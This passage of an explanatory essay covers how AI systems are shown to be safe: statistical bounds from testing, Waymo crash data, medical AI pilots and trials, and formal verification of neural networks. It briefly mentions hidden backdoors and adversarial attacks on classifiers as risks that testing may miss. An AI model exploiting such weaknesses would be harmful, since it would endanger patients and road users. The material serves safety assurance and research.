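A lender can disadvantage a group without using or knowing anyone's race. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a settlement that the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to in July 2025 over its AI underwriting models. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, one disputed input was the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. A careful borrower would thus score worse if earlier students from the same college had often defaulted. The attorney general alleged that this harmed Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. No court ruled on the allegations, and the "AI underwriting models" may not have been deep networks.

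US lawyers call this kind of harm disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral falls more heavily on a protected group without sufficient justification. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, will no longer use disparate impact under the main lending statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, and it is unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

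The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) and three other organisations sued on 27 May to stop the rule, arguing that the Bureau exceeded its authority (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Intentional discrimination and refusing a loan without giving reasons remain illegal. States can still enforce their own laws, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows claims of disparate impact. But a lender at less risk of federal action has less reason to compare approval rates between groups, and a bias like the one alleged against Earnest is hard to find without that comparison.

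EU law forbids indirect discrimination. Directives from 2000 and 2004 apply the ban to race and sex in the supply of services, including credit. If a lender's practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage, the lender must show that the practice has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, bans discrimination in granting consumer credit on more grounds, including disability and age.

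### Is unequal error a safety problem?

A critic could accept all this evidence and still argue that it concerns justice, not safety. Two networks could each miss 5% of tumours, one by missing 5% in every group and the other by missing 23% in a group that makes up a tenth of the patients with tumours and 3% in everyone else. The same number of people would go undiagnosed, so an engineer who only counts the harm would have no reason to prefer either network.

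However, the 5% figure is wrong for everyone who uses the second network. A patient in the smaller group faces more than four times the stated risk, and a late cancer diagnosis is a physical harm. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) also links bias to physical harm in driving, where missing some kinds of people more often could mean hitting them more often. The average also depends on the mix of patients. At a clinic where the smaller group accounts for 60% of tumours, the first network still misses 5% of all tumours, but the second misses 15%, three times what anyone relying on the average would have expected.

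The objection is stronger for lending, where the direct harm from a wrong refusal is financial rather than physical. Since miss rates can be equal across groups and still be too high, a better safety requirement is a maximum miss rate for every group. The developer then needs enough cases from each group to check that the network meets it.

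## What testing and a good track record can show

The argument for safety assurance is that testing alone cannot put a low enough upper limit on the rate of rare errors. That limit depends mainly on the number of trials, and it is easy to calculate for a system that has never failed.

### The rule of three

Suppose a network fails on each trial with probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures cannot conclude that *p* is zero, but can rule out any value that would have made such a clean record unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the highest rate the tester cannot rule out satisfies

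(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system has no failures in *n* trials, 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

Only trials in which the failure could have happened count towards *n*. If 100 of 1,000 test patients have pneumonia and an X-ray network catches all of them, *n* is 100, and the network might still miss up to 3% of pneumonias. The hazard table for a landing aircraft limits a vision system to missing the runway at most once in 10,000 approaches and giving a wrong pitch angle at most once in a billion. Showing that the system meets these limits would take 30,000 approaches without a miss and 3 billion without a wrong angle.

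### Miles and flight hours

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

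Real fleets do have crashes, so it is more useful to ask whether they have fewer than people do. If *H* is the human rate and λ the fleet's true rate, the miles needed are about

*n* = λ ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − λ))².

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and the 0.842 gives the comparison an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
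|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a failure, to show the fleet is no worse | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to show the fleet is 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Small improvements are very hard to confirm because the formula squares the difference between the two rates. Showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock add that the human rate is uncertain and changing, having fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

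Fleets have grown since 2016. In late November, FutureSearch estimated that Waymo was driving 6 million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles would take 46 weeks and 11 billion would take 35 years. But Waymo can drive that far only because its cars are already in service, so Kalra and Paddock are still right that test driving cannot establish a low death rate before release.

Butler and Finelli made a similar argument about aircraft software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a program is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, it must run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

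Finding and fixing faults one at a time does not shorten the wait enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If it kept falling at the same pace, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to find. This calculation assumes that every repair improves the program, which is optimistic for neural networks because retraining one to correct an error can introduce others.

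Adding a second system does not remove the need for extensive testing, because two programs, like two readers of the same scan, can fail on the same inputs. If each program fails on one input in 10,000, they fail together on one in 100 million only if their failures are independent. Even a slight correlation makes joint failures much more common. To confirm the one-in-100-million rate directly, a tester would need to run 300 million inputs without a joint failure.

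Systems that receive few inputs in real use are easier to test, because testers can feed them inputs much faster. An X-ray network that takes a tenth of a second per scan could process a million stored scans in about 28 hours. But as Butler and Finelli point out, testers must also determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. A hospital would need a reliable diagnosis for each of the million scans.

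### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physicians will check the AI's work in three stages. A physician will approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

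If the physician finds no errors among the first 100, the upper bound on the error rate is 3%. After 500, the bound is 0.6% with no errors, or 0.95% with one. The first 100 would almost certainly expose an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, since it would have about one chance in 38,000 of getting through them without an error. An AI that was wrong 1% of the time would have a 37% chance.

Whether a 0.6% rate of unsafe prescriptions is low enough depends on what an error does to the patient. Utah's pilot covers only topical treatments, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). The wrong cream will usually irritate the skin or leave the acne as it was, so Utah needs less evidence of safety than it would if the AI could also prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. If isotretinoin were included, one unsafe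 prescription in 167 would be far too many.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has a longer review period. Physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If physicians found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% after the first 250 patients and 0.24% after all 1,250.

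These bounds cover only errors that the reviewing physician notices. A physician may accept a doubtful prescription because the AI suggested it, or may not know about an allergy that the patient forgot to mention. If physicians checked a sample of 50 acne prescriptions a week, they would need another 50 weeks without finding an error to lower the bound to 0.1%, and the pilot is due to last only 12 months.

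Utah does not present the Doctronic pilot as proof of safety. The state's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), makes clear that the arrangement is not an endorsement. *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), a letter about the pilot, describes each such agreement as a "controlled test", which is a fair description of what a few hundred reviewed cases can provide.

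### When the trials do not add up

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that the system and its operating conditions stay the same.

Suppose a hospital tests a network on 3,000 scans, 30 from each of 100 patients, and finds no errors. If the network tends to get either all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the test amounts to about 100 independent trials. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is then about 3%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent scans would give. Testing a self-driving car thousands of times on the same few streets has the same weakness.

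Software updates limit how many miles each version of a driving network covers. Suppose a fleet covers 6 million miles a week and its developer updates the network every six weeks. Each version then covers 36 million miles. If nobody dies, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 8.3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly eight times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The miles driven by older versions are still some evidence, because a new version probably behaves like the old one in most situations. But the developer needs another way to show that it does, since they cannot distinguish a harmless update from a dangerous one by mileage alone.

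Moving to a new city changes the conditions a self-driving car faces. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's figures for Atlanta, where Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. However, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time (e^−1.2 ≈ 0.30). The 95% upper bound on Waymo's crash rate is 3/1.2, or 2.5 times the human rate. Waymo's record in other cities makes such a high rate unlikely, but only to the extent that Atlanta's roads resemble theirs.

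### When outcomes are good enough

With enough cases, a system's outcomes can show that it does better than people, even if nobody can explain how it works. This is the best argument against further assurance, and driverless cars now provide strong evidence for it.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same cities and years. The researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. They counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, while human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was therefore 68% lower, and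 its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

The comparison required a lot of judgement, because driverless-car companies must report minor incidents that human drivers often do not. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies and classed only 22% as serious enough to report. Even if they had wrongly left out as many Waymo crashes as they counted, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower than human drivers'. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that people fail to report about half of all crashes, so the study may understate Waymo's advantage.

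Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven too little there to support a firm conclusion.

The evidence on severe crashes comes mainly from Waymo itself. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a peer-reviewed study of more than 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. Waymo's latest figures, which cover 271 million miles up to June 2026, show 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55. This implies about three such crashes instead of 58. With three crashes, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is 7.75, so a count this low would be very unlikely if the true reduction were less than 87%.

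Waymo's cars should be compared with whoever would otherwise be driving, so it is reasonable that the average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, though a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, so the figures do not show how they would do on unmapped country roads.

A randomised trial makes it easier to get a fair comparison group. The Swedish MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two methods of reading their mammograms. In one group, two radiologists read every exam, as is usual in Europe. In the other, a deep-learning program scored each exam for risk, then two radiologists read the exams with the highest scores and one read the rest. Screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, and the AI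 group needed 44% fewer readings.

The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, are about interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which include cancers that the screening missed. There were 82 among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 women in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial therefore shows that screening with AI was not much worse on this measure. Screening with AI also found more cancers overall, though some of them might never have harmed the patient.

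MASAI is strong evidence for using that program the way the trial did. But at least one radiologist read every exam, so the trial does not show that the software could safely clear women on its own, as Vara's product can now do in Europe. A trial of that use would have to count the cancers in exams that no radiologist had read.

### The cost of waiting for more proof

If a system is already safer than people, delaying it leads to more deaths. Kalra and Paddock describe this as the error of not recognising that driverless cars are better when they are. Waymo estimates that at 4 million miles a week, its cars prevent one crash with serious or fatal injuries every eight days and thirteen crashes with any injury every week. If those figures are right, stopping the fleet for a year to collect more evidence would lead to about 46 more crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 680 more with any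 injury. The increases would be smaller if many passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home.

The benefit of waiting is the chance to discover a serious hidden fault. Suppose a system would save *a* lives a year if it has no such fault. If it has one, which regulators think has probability *q*, it would cost *b* lives before anyone could stop it. Releasing the system a year earlier then saves lives on average if

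(1 − *q*)*a* > *qb*.

If *a* is 50 and *b* is 500, an early release is worthwhile as long as *q* is below about 9%. If *b* is 5,000, *q* has to be below 1%. A good record on ordinary crashes is evidence about *a*, but much weaker evidence about *q* and *b*, because a rare fault that affects the whole fleet at once may not appear in the record until it causes harm.

Regulators can lower *b* by letting a system expand in stages and stopping it when problems appear, which requires effective checks after release. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and rules that change as evidence accumulates. Gathering more evidence often doesn't require delaying release, because a company can analyse its network or test it in simulation while its cars carry passengers. The argument against delay applies most strongly to a regulator who keeps a system with a record like Waymo's off the road until someone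 can explain every output.

### Rare, severe and correlated failures

The results for Waymo and MASAI show that outcomes can establish that a system is safer than the people it replaces, even if the system is opaque, when errors are common enough to count and conditions are stable. Anyone who argues for safety assurance has to concede this. The premise that testing cannot bound errors tightly enough is true only of rarer failures.

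Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are still too few to show that its cars cause no more deaths than human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo would need 275 million miles to show that it is no worse. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but this inference assumes that about the same share of serious crashes are fatal for driverless cars as for human drivers, and a network may fail in ways that people do not.

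Correlated failures are harder to rule out, because only the occasions on which they could have happened count as trials. Suppose a fault appears only when a power cut switches off every traffic light in a city, and could then make hundreds of cars fail together. A fleet that has driven 271 million miles through five such power cuts without trouble has had only five trials. The exact version of the rule then gives an upper bound of 45% for the chance of failure in the next power cut.

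Waymo has a low average crash rate, but faults have still affected its whole fleet. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) links to the site's report of a June recall over cars that failed to recognise closed freeways. A low crash rate can also hide a higher risk to children or a backdoor that no one has used yet.

One company's safety record does not apply to another company's cars. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the IIHS researchers could not calculate crash rates for its competitors. Companies without such a record need other evidence, and Waymo also needs it for situations its cars have rarely or never met. Simulations can recreate some of these situations, and mathematical proofs can cover inputs that no one has tried.

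## Formal verification: proving properties of a network

Formal verification proves that a network has a property for every input in a stated set, while testing checks only the inputs that somebody tried. Testing the whole set is rarely possible. If 20 pixels of an X-ray can each take 256 brightness values, there are about 10⁴⁸ possible images.

A verification question consists of a network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a condition on the output. The property holds if

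*f*(*x*) meets the condition for every *x* in *X*.

The property fails if even one input, called a counterexample, breaks the condition. Suppose a network correctly labels an X-ray "pneumonia", and a hospital wants to know whether changing each pixel by at most ε could alter the label. Then *X* is the set of images within ε of the original, and the condition is that "pneumonia" keeps the highest score.

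A verifier is a program that tries to answer such questions. It is sound if its answers are always right, so when it reports a proof, no counterexample exists. It is complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time and memory. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown".

### A small example

Take a network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, which both lie between −1 and 1, and the output

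*y* = ReLU(*a* + *b*) + ReLU(*a* − *b*).

We want to prove that *y* is never more than 3.

The simplest method works out the range of each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. Both *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 2, and *y* lies between 0 and 4. These interval bounds are sound, but they are too loose to prove the property. In fact, *y* cannot reach 4, because *a* + *b* is 2 only when *b* is 1, and *a* − *b* is 2 only when *b* is −1. The bounds are loose because the method computes each neuron's range separately, even though both neurons depend on the same *b*.

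Another method splits the problem into cases. A ReLU is active when it passes its input on unchanged and inactive when it outputs zero. Once we fix which ReLUs are active, *y* is a weighted sum.

| ReLU(*a* + *b*) | ReLU(*a* − *b*) | *y* | Largest possible *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2*a* | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | *a* + *b* | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | *a* − *b* | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

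The four cases cover every input, so the true maximum is 2 and the property holds. Splitting is sound and complete because standard algorithms can find the exact maximum of a weighted sum in each case.

### Why the cases multiply

Each ReLU that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases to check, so *k* of them can require up to 2ᵏ cases, or about a billion when *k* is 30. A smaller input set helps because more ReLUs stay active, or stay inactive, throughout the set and need no splitting.

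No known method avoids this growth on every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but every known way of finding one can take exponentially long. A method that was always fast would also solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. Proving that no counterexample exists is co-NP-complete, as Wurm notes. Most theorists expect that some true statements of this kind have no short proof at all. (Searching for a backdoor's trigger is harder still.)

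These results describe the networks that are hardest to verify. For networks that people actually train, a verifier can often rule out most cases without examining them.

### Bound propagation with branching

The best current verifiers do this by combining better bounds with splitting. In place of a simple range, they bound each undecided ReLU with straight lines. If a neuron's input *z* lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive, then

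ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).

In the example, *l* is −2 and *u* is 2, so each ReLU is at most *z*/2 + 1. Adding the two bounds gives

*y* ≤ (*a* + *b*)/2 + 1 + (*a* − *b*)/2 + 1 = *a* + 2 ≤ 3.

This proves the property without splitting any neuron. The lines keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs, so *b* cancels out.

Suppose we wanted to prove that *y* is at most 2.5. The bound of 3 is too loose, so the verifier branches on one ReLU. If *a* + *b* is negative, ReLU(*a* + *b*) is 0, so *y* is at most (*a* − *b*)/2 + 1. This is never more than 2, so that branch needs no more work. If *a* + *b* is positive, the bound is still 3, so the verifier also splits on *a* − *b* and gets a maximum of 2 in both cases. It has examined three cases instead of four. In a large network, one good bound can remove a branch containing billions of cases.

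One form of abstract interpretation calculates with a simpler set that is certain to contain all the true values. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* describes abstract interpretation as the most popular framework for efficiently analysing realistic networks.

### Networks that keep aircraft apart

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers had worked out the best advice for each situation and stored it in a huge table. They then trained 45 networks, with 300 ReLUs each, to imitate the table while taking up about a thousandth of the space. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the two aircraft's speeds. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict",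 which means no turn.

Because these inputs are physical quantities, an engineer can write a meaningful requirement as a set of ranges. For example, Katz and colleagues proved that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does if that aircraft is close and on a collision course.

Their method, Reluplex, first solves only the network's linear equations and lets the ReLUs temporarily break the rule max(0, *x*). It then repairs the broken ReLUs one at a time, splitting a ReLU into its two cases only when necessary. *DeepSafe* (2017), which used Reluplex to check robustness, explains that the method is sound and complete and can often disregard many of the ReLUs. Reluplex handled networks about ten times larger than earlier verifiers could.

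Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 standard questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The tools proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

Even a full set of proofs like these would not show that the aircraft stay apart, because each property concerns a single piece of advice, while the real system gives new advice every second as both aircraft move. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft together. They generously assumed that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows advice instantly, and the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed.

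They started from every possible near-collision, with the aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. They then calculated backwards, one second at a time, to see whether the aircraft could have got there from a safe distance of more than ten nautical miles. To keep the number of situations finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. When they could not prove the rounded system safe, they made the grid finer until they found collisions that also occur with the original networks and no rounding. They could guarantee safety for the rounded system only by restricting the aircraft's speed further.

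### The 2026 competition

The verification competition has run every year since 2020. Its regular track in 2026 had 3,373 questions about 467 networks, each with a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with branching. It settled 3,164 of the questions (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

Researchers proposed questions that tools might answer within minutes, and almost a third of these questions concern two networks that classify sentences, each with only about 4,000 parameters. A developer who picks a network at random should therefore not expect a 94% chance of success. The winner's results on individual sets of questions are more informative than the overall 94%.

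| Network | Parameters | Changes the proof must cover | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | From one colour value to all 150,528 | 18 of 18 proved |
| Two small vision transformers | About 70,000 each | Up to 1/255 in every value | 123 of 200 proved |
| Simplified object detector | Far fewer than the detector it imitates | Small changes to a 52-by-52-pixel image | 66 of 72 proved |
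| Three road-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Five limits, from 1 to 15 | None proved, 36 of 45 disproved |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees | 93 of 100 proved, 6 disproved |

The largest network, VGG16, was the easiest to verify because difficulty depends more on the number of undecided neurons than on the number of parameters. A slight change to a few pixels leaves most neurons clearly active or clearly inactive. VGG16 also uses only simple operations, while transformers multiply together values that all depend on the input, and straight lines bound these products less tightly. The transformer questions were also harder because the researchers who proposed them had removed those that a basic method could prove.

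The VGG16 result is therefore less impressive than the figure of 138 million suggests. When Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) introduced these questions in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, a file-format problem ruled out changes to the whole image. The 2026 questions include such changes, but Ladner and colleagues do not give their size, and a proof for a tiny change is little evidence of safety.

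The transformers are also very different from anything a hospital would use. They have two and three layers and correctly label 59.8% and 62.2% of CIFAR-10's small images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary networks. For most of the networks in the table, the proofs cover changes too small for a person to notice. The proof about camera movement is an extreme example, because it covers a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre and a camera on a moving car shakes by much more.

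### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network labels correctly and that a verifier proves will keep the same label under any change within the limit. It can underestimate the network's true robustness because the verifier may run out of time. Robust accuracy under attack can overestimate true robustness.

Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks trained to make such proofs easier. The table shows the network with the higher certified accuracy in each category. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

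| Images and size limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Questions that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At the 8/255 limit, the most robust network on the RobustBench leaderboard withstands attacks on 75.28% of CIFAR-10 images, more than twice the certified figure. The main reason for the difference is that training a network to have tight bounds makes it much less accurate. Verifier timeouts explain very little of it, because certified accuracy would rise only to 36.8% if every query that timed out had a favourable answer. The leaderboard network may be robust on many more images, but nobody has proved that it is.

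For most uses this is a poor trade-off. A network that mislabels 43% of ordinary images is no use to a hospital, even if its other answers come with guarantees. The proofs also take a lot of computing. Across the six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 questions reached the 1,000-second limit without an answer, taking more than 800 hours in total.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee but works on networks of any size, because it only has to run the network. The user adds random noise to an image thousands of times, runs the network on every noisy copy and takes the most common label. Moving the original image slightly hardly changes the cloud of noisy copies around it, so the vote cannot change much either. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the winning label stays the same for every perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

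*R* = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and *p* is the probability, above one half, that the network gives a noisy copy the winning label.

The guarantee is probabilistic because the user has to estimate *p* from a sample. Suppose the network labels all of 10,000 noisy copies "pneumonia". By the rule of three, *p* is at least 0.9997 with 95% confidence. With a σ of 0.25, *R* is then about 0.86. A change of 1/255 to each of the 150,528 values in a colour image has a Euclidean norm of 1.52, which is larger than *R*. The guarantee would therefore not cover this change even with a unanimous vote, although it would cover larger changes to a few pixels.

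The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original network, so a hospital would have to run the network thousands of times for each diagnosis. The noise also tends to make the labels less accurate.

Some tools in the competition offer another kind of probabilistic guarantee, based on a sample of inputs from the set being checked. This can scale to larger networks, but it allows for a small share of inputs that violate the property, and an attacker would look for those. Randomised smoothing avoids this weakness because its guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius if the estimate of *p* is right.

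### Rounding errors

Most proofs treat a network's values as exact numbers, but computers round them. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. The result of a long sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions, and the same network can give slightly different outputs on different chips. A proof about the exact network may not hold for the rounded version that runs in a car.

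This has caused trouble in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the question's conditions, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both answers could count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the conditions exactly, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how a computer runs the network.

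The usual way to handle rounding error is to prove a slightly stronger property than necessary. If "pneumonia" leads by at least 0.01 throughout the input set, and rounding can change the lead by no more than 0.0001, the proof also holds for the real program. A verifier can also include rounding in its calculations, as the French tool PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. Both methods seem adequate for properties that hold by a comfortable margin, and an engineer should be suspicious of a property that holds only narrowly anyway.

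Hardware faults are harder to deal with. Radiation can flip a bit in an aircraft's memory and change a weight. Wurm proved that networks with no nonlinear steps, which are otherwise easy to verify, become hard to verify if their weights can vary within even very small ranges.

### Faulty verifiers

Verifiers are programs and have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the winner had one answer marked incorrect, on a set of questions designed to hide counterexamples from the usual attacks. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, including 86 on the sentence classifiers. This count also includes missing or invalid counterexamples, so not all 94 were necessarily false proofs. But some tools do report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the most extreme ones, and reports that the property holds if none of them breaks it. Its developer describes these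 answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

False proofs are hard to notice because often nobody knows the right answer. ACT, a tool that finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while the competition's winner reported proofs for 123. ACT's result may be genuine, but a program that always answered "proved" would probably have done just as well, because the researchers who set those questions had removed nearly all the ones with known counterexamples. On other questions, ACT had ten answers marked incorrect.

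Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, therefore built networks for which they could work out the right answer by hand. In one design, pairs of neurons receive the same signal *s*, and one neuron has a larger constant than the other. If *b* is greater than *c*, then

ReLU(*s* + *b*) − ReLU(*s* + *c*) ≥ 0

for every *s*. The correct label's score is a positive number plus the average of many such differences, and every other label scores zero, so no input can change the label. A verifier that bounds the two neurons separately misses this, much as interval bounds missed the shared *b* in the small example. Using designs like this one to test five leading verifiers, Troxell and colleagues found several problems with numerical tolerances and a programming bug.

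Besides better tests, researchers are working on verifiers that write out each proof in full, so that a much simpler program can check it. The competition's organisers hope to require this eventually. It would then matter less who or what wrote the verifier. Developers built Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It settled 3,108 questions, and none of its answers was marked incorrect, but independent checking would be a stronger reason to trust it than a good score. However, a proof that splits into millions of cases takes a long time to write out and check.

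### No formula for a pedestrian

Formal verification requires a precise statement of the property to be proved, which better software cannot supply. A condition such as "the other aircraft is close and on a collision course" translates into ranges of distance, angle and speed. But nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian or a tumour, which is largely why networks are trained to recognise them.

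Researchers usually prove robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to every image sufficiently similar to a given image. The proof covers only images close to ones that somebody has already labelled, and new patients will have different scans. It also doesn't show that the label is correct. If a network labels a scan of a tumour as healthy, a proof of robustness guarantees that it will give the same wrong label to every similar image.

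The same difficulty arises with text. The competition included two sentence classifiers, and one is meant to screen questions for medical chatbots. Its developers made many rewordings of each sentence, turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and used verifiers to try to prove that all points in the smallest box containing these lists get the same label. Across both classifiers, the property held for 418 boxes and failed for 662. But a patient may phrase a question in a way that falls outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

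Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) divide the proof that a whole system is safe into three parts. One concerns the network's raw inputs and outputs, and verifiers can often supply it. Another shows that if the program responds correctly to meaningful quantities, such as the distance to an obstacle, the system behaves safely in its environment. The third has to connect the raw inputs with those quantities, but the slides show only question marks for this part and give no method.

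A specification can include a second network that generates images. In a set of competition questions about driving, a generator produces a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and another network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance across a range of distances and surroundings. The winner proved 8 of the 21 properties and disproved 12. This kind of specification is much more useful than pixel robustness, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include a vehicle half hidden by glare.

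Another reply is to verify only the parts of a system whose inputs have clear meanings. Lenders are well placed to do this, because a rule such as "a higher income never lowers the score, if everything else stays the same" is a complete specification. Wurm shows that checking this kind of rule, called monotonicity, is as hard in the worst case as ordinary verification, and that existing verifiers can do it without modification. The same is true of counterfactual fairness, which roughly requires that a decision would have been the same if the applicant had belonged to a different group. A trained network may not have these properties. In the competition's smaller extended track, tools found counterexamples to all 50 monotonicity properties proposed for the aircraft networks.

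### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from single networks to the effects of AI on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that developers of powerful AI should provide a mathematical model of how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as a very low limit on the chance of serious harm per year.

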